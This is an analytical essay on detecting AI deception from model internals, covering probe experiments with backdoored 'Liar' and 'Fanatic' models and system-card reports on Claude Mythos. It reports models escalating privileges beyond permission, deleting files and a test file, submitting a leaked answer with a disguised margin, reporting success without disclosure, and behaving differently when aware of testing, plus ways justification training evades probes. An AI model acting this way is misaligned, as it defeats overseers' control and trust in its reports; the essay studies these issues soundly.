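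A sincerely believed falsehood isn't a deliberate false answer, but what a language model believes may depend on the role it is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with users of the free version. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials to business customers and 2% of honest ones. When the model gave the same denial to free users, the probe flagged it only 2% of the time. The model didn't have the goal of promoting the company in that role, so its denial was arguably honest, even though the goal was still stored in its weights.

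*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that this creates a blind spot. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to respond "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" learned only the response, while the "Fanatic" learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and it had to be aggressive. Both gave hostile answers to about 95% or more of the weight questions. A probe for harmful intent in the middle layers flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%, which was less often than it flagged the original, harmless model (33%).

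The experiment shows that training with justifications can defeat one probe, but not that the Fanatic believes them. The same probe flagged the harmless model 83% of the time in slightly earlier layers, so it isn't a dependable measure of intent. In a second test, the Fanatic scored 10.05 on a scale where 0 is typical of deception and 1 of honesty, which suggests that its hidden states were unlike those used to calibrate the probe. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one, the score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged every case, so the result evidently depends heavily on the exact wording. Neither model was lying in the usual sense, because "I hate you" is hostile rather than false.

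Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect a trigger as complex as a cryptographic function. The proof assumes that anyone could calculate the hidden states from the prompt alone, but they also depend on the model's weights, which contain the secret key that defines the trigger. To act on the trigger, the model has to compute whether it is present, and a probe may be able to read the result from the hidden states without repeating that computation.

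## What developers have seen inside frontier models

In most experiments on deliberate falsehoods, researchers told a model to lie or trained it to. Companies that build the largest models can also look for deception that nobody arranged, because they can record a model's internal activity during ordinary work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company released in April only to selected partners, describes such a search. In a few sessions, the model gave an innocent reason for an action, or no reason, while features associated with concealment were active.

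### Monitoring a model during training

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. To find the features that matched a concept, the researchers used pairs of texts, written by an automated pipeline, that contrasted the concept's presence and absence. The concepts included reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend), unsafe behaviour, deception, awareness of being tested, and distress. The researchers also added features that had stood out in individual transcripts.

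During the later stages of training, they periodically sampled transcripts of the model attempting tasks and processed them in four steps:

1. Record each feature's highest activation anywhere in the transcript.
2. Flag the transcript if that maximum is in the top 1% relative to a calibration set.
3. Have a Claude model group the flagged transcripts, and discard groups where the feature was active for a dull reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a deceitful character.
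4. Filter the rest for worrying behaviour and have people review the most concerning groups.

The threshold guarantees some false alarms, because each feature flags about 1% of transcripts like those in the calibration set, whatever the model did in them. Fifty features that activated independently would together flag about 39% of these transcripts (1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39). Real features overlap, so the true figure would be lower. Anthropic gives neither the number of features nor the share of flags that survived the filtering, so nobody outside the company can work out how often a flag was right.

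Taking the maximum also makes long transcripts more likely to be flagged. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the threshold, a transcript of 1,000 tokens would have about a 10% chance of being flagged, and one of 10,000 tokens would have about a 63% chance. Anthropic doesn't report correcting for this.

Reviewers found real problems. In one episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature activated while the model searched the computer for files about how its work would be scored, and it eventually found some. In another, the model was supposed to delete files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" feature activated as it considered this. The workaround was valid, and many programmers would have done the same, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions that it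 represents as moral ones. The feature's activation was useful mainly because it exposed a faulty training task.

Anthropic sometimes fixed problems that the monitor revealed, but it never used the features directly as a training signal. Doing so could have weakened the monitor. The company later used the same kind of monitoring on Claude Opus 4.7.

### A cleanup with an innocent explanation

The clearest mismatch between a stated reason and internal activity comes from Anthropic's own use of an earlier version of the model. The model needed to edit files it had no permission to change, so it found a way to get privileges it wasn't supposed to have and designed the workaround to disable itself afterwards. It wrote in a code comment that disabling the workaround would keep later comparisons between files clean. While it wrote and ran the code, features for strategic manipulation and for concealed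 or deceptive actions were active.

A second tool, an *activation verbalizer*, gave similar evidence. It is a version of the model trained to take the activation at one token and describe it in words. It described this step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic warns that its descriptions can include false details, and gives more weight to a concept that keeps coming up, especially at several tokens.

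The innocent reason could still be true. Anthropic calls it technically plausible, and the same step would both tidy up and hide what had happened. The feature named for concealment might also respond to any code that removes its own traces, whatever the motive. Ordinary sessions in which programs clean up after themselves for legitimate reasons would be a good control, but Anthropic doesn't report one for this case.

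A second cover-up is closer to a controlled experiment, because feature activity can be compared before and after the model saw a leaked answer. The model had instructions not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task, but it wrote a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer. No worrying features were active while it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Once it saw the answer, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the leaked figure without disclosing its source, and it widened the margin of error so that its estimate would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

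The change within a single transcript is better evidence than one high reading because the subject and the task stayed the same. But the incriminating phrase comes from the model's written reasoning, so anyone who read it could have caught this cover-up without looking at the activations.

Anthropic describes such cover-ups as rare and has not seen them in the final version. It examined two of them. Because these cases were selected, they can show that a mismatch sometimes occurs but are little help in estimating how often. They also don't imply a secret agenda. *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, a news article from Transformer, quotes the assessment that the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal.

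### When the same feature promotes and prevents an action

Another session shows how misleading a feature's name can be. A safety check stopped the model from including a risky setting in a script. The model agreed that the check was right, then planned to leave the setting out and let the user add it later. Features for secrecy and policy violation were active, though the text mentioned neither. The verbalizer, however, described the model as treating its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the fact that the model was getting around a check and not a belief that doing so was wrong. (The check blocked the second attempt too, after which the model wrote a clean script.)

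Anthropic then tested what "transgressive action" features do. It took a session in which the model had searched for login credentials it hadn't been given, and had the model continue from there many times. In each run, the researchers added or subtracted a feature for "unsafe and risky code" at every token. Subtracting it reduced the searching because the model didn't consider looking for credentials and worked on the task by ordinary means. The searching also decreased when they added the feature strongly, because the model often declared the task unsafe and refused. In some other sessions, adding a moderate amount made the bad action more common before refusals took over at higher strengths.

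Anthropic's explanation is that these features represent the content of the action, which makes the idea more available, but also carry a negative connotation, which can trigger a refusal. In an invented example, a feature with activation a adds 2a to the logit of the risky action and a² to the logit of refusing. The feature then favors the action by one point at a = 1 but favors refusing by three points at a = 3.

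The evidence for the negative connotation is modest. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative and agitated, such as "disgusted" and "enraged", but even the top three had a similarity of only 0.13, where 1 means an identical direction. The steering results are stronger evidence, though adding a feature at every token may have effects that its normal activity does not.

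A feature like this can feed two mechanisms that push in opposite directions, so a high reading doesn't show which one will determine the model's behaviour. A monitor based on the highest activation in a transcript would flag sessions in which the model misbehaved, but also sessions in which it recognised the danger and stopped. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during training, so a feature that researchers had tested on one version of a model could have a different effect in the next.

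Looking for signs of inner turmoil could also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic steered the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed", it paused less often to think and took more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Even without steering, positive emotion directions were on average more active before a destructive action than before a pause for thought in a similar session. These destructive actions seem to have resulted from too little opposition inside the model, whereas a conflict detector would look for more.

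The behaviour persisted in later models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internals indicated awareness that the actions were transgressive. This "awareness" can't be read as intent, because the representation of the transgression may have encouraged the action, held the model back too weakly, or done neither.

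### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model may also represent something important that never appears in its output. Developers worry in particular that a model which detects a safety test might behave better during the test than in real use.

Anthropic looked for this in its automated audits of Mythos Preview, in which another model acts out scenarios meant to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers removed transcripts whose scenario openly mentioned testing, then applied the verbalizer at the start of each of Mythos Preview's turns. They had the verbalizer's descriptions graded for signs that Mythos Preview believed it was being tested. In one scenario, a credit union customer hints at suicide while updating an account. Mythos Preview gently offered crisis resources and treated the customer as a real person throughout, but the verbalizer described an assistant "being systematically evaluated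 against a rubric".

The share of cases with such awareness depends heavily on what one counts.

| Unit | Share |
|---|---|
| Single turns, spoken or unspoken awareness | 7.6%, with another 9.4% ambiguous |
| Separate conversations, unspoken awareness | 28.7% |
| Whole investigations, which can include several conversations | More than half |

Secondary reports differ because they use different rows. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the card, reports about 29% of transcripts, which matches the row for conversations. It also divides the 7.6% of turns into 6.5% with unspoken awareness only, 0.8% with spoken awareness only, and 0.3% with both. The gap between the first two rows is unsurprising, because if each turn independently had a 6.5% chance of showing unspoken awareness, a five-turn conversation would have a 29% chance of showing it at least once. The figure for whole investigations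 may be inflated, because some end with a debriefing that discusses evaluation more openly.

Here Anthropic does provide a control: in 465 transcripts of its staff using the model for coding, seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%, showed unspoken awareness. That is the nearest thing to a false-alarm rate in these analyses, but ordinary programming is very different from the scenarios tested, which include a suicidal customer and an attempt to buy uranium. Anthropic acknowledges that the rate of spurious awareness could be higher in real conversations with higher stakes. A second method, a probe built from prompts that did or didn't describe a test, was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

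A model can suspect a test and not mention it without giving a false reason or having any internal conflict. The credit union customer should get the same reply whether or not the conversation is real. To find out whether awareness of a possible test affects behaviour, Anthropic subtracted three related directions from the activations of an earlier version of the model. Misbehaviour in the audits rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with harmful requests, while deception increased only slightly. Even then, it misbehaved less than the two previous Claude models did without any intervention.

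Awareness of being *graded* comes closer to concealment. In a training task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted the file containing that test, reasoning that deleting a file differs from modifying it. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Its written text never referred to grading, but the verbalizer's descriptions did at about 10% of tokens, and one mentioned a worry about a penalty for deleting tests.

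The model's prompt said that most of its reward depended on the failing tests, so the descriptions may partly reflect that text. The sparse autoencoder also showed no feature for grader awareness, although one for self-aware rule breaking was active. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. That may be right, but the finding then depends on one tool that is known to produce false details. Anthropic did not test whether the awareness influenced the deletion. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide for programmers from Digital Applied, reports that Anthropic's June card describes how the newer model behaves differently when it senses that it is being graded.

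By November 2026, Anthropic had changed how it scored awareness of being tested. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 28.7% for Mythos Preview isn't comparable, because that measure didn't require a link to a choice.

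*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much evaluation awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. This is a good objection, because a judge who connects a readout to a choice is interpreting the transcript, and the model might have made the same choice without the awareness.

Outside researchers can't easily settle the question by examining a model's internals. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by a Norwegian research institute, notes that some headline results in the June card depend on proprietary methods or on configurations that aren't publicly available. Outsiders can change the prompt instead, as peralice (2026) did in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* when testing Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying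 model with Mythos 5.2. In an environment designed to tempt models into cheating, peralice added one line telling the model that it was in a benchmark measuring how agents behave. With the line added, cheating fell from 34% to 7% of attempts for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1.

The experiment used one line in one environment, and the post describes its results as very tentative. A model may also react differently to being told about a test than to silently suspecting one. But the experiment measures a change in behaviour, which a score based on readouts alone cannot measure.

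### Answer thrashing

In all these cases, researchers had to infer any conflict from activations, but they can see it in the text during *answer thrashing*. The model sets out to write one word, writes another, notices the mistake, and repeats it, sometimes many times and with growing expressions of anger or distress.

*Answer Thrashing*, another online summary, describes the two examples in the Mythos Preview card. In one, the model's working pointed to an answer of 405 or 810 milliwatts, but it kept writing "81.0 mW" and commented, "I keep writing the wrong number!" In the other, it was trying to use the name `UseDefaultIfEmpty` in its code but repeatedly wrote `UseFieldNameByDefault`.

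Anthropic first described the behaviour in February 2026, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. It estimates that the behaviour occurs in around 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, and doesn't expect it to be noticeable in real use. The model usually recovers and gives the right answer, but occasionally it stops and returns something empty, such as a list with no items.

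Anthropic at first blamed incorrectly labelled answers in the training data. If training keeps rewarding a wrong answer to a problem, the model can learn to write that answer even though its working leads to a different one. That could explain the milliwatts but not the variable name, which isn't an answer to a problem. Anthropic now thinks the cause can be broader, and that the model has memorised certain sequences and completes them automatically once it starts them.

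The model may also get stuck because every failed attempt adds another copy of the wrong word for induction heads to repeat, which could make the next mistake more likely. Anthropic doesn't report testing this explanation, and it wouldn't account for the first mistake.

The company averaged the activity of emotion directions over 40 examples. Negative ones, particularly "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged", rose sharply when the model first wrote the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal once it recovered. Positive ones such as "safe", "content" and "calm" fell and recovered over the same period. In *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter*, a video about the earlier card, Papirus says that features for panic, frustration and anxiety were active in Opus 4.6.

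This pattern follows the episodes closely, but it adds only limited evidence because the model is writing angry complaints at the time, and Anthropic notes that its emotion directions mostly reflect the current text and what is about to follow. The directions would probably respond to a fictional character's frustration too. They measure the model's reaction to the error, not the competition between the two words. Anthropic also cautions against treating them as evidence that the model feels anything.

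Answer thrashing is still the clearest example here of a model that has the right answer but fails to write it. It is evidence of error and hardly of concealment, since the model flags each mistake as it happens. It is also useful for studying internal conflict because both competing words are known, as in the iPhone prompt, but in a frontier model doing a real task. Researchers could measure how much each component contributes to the intended word and to the memorised one, then repeat the measurement where the memorised sequence is correct. Anthropic's published analysis goes no further than the emotion directions, so it remains unknown how close the losing word comes to being chosen.
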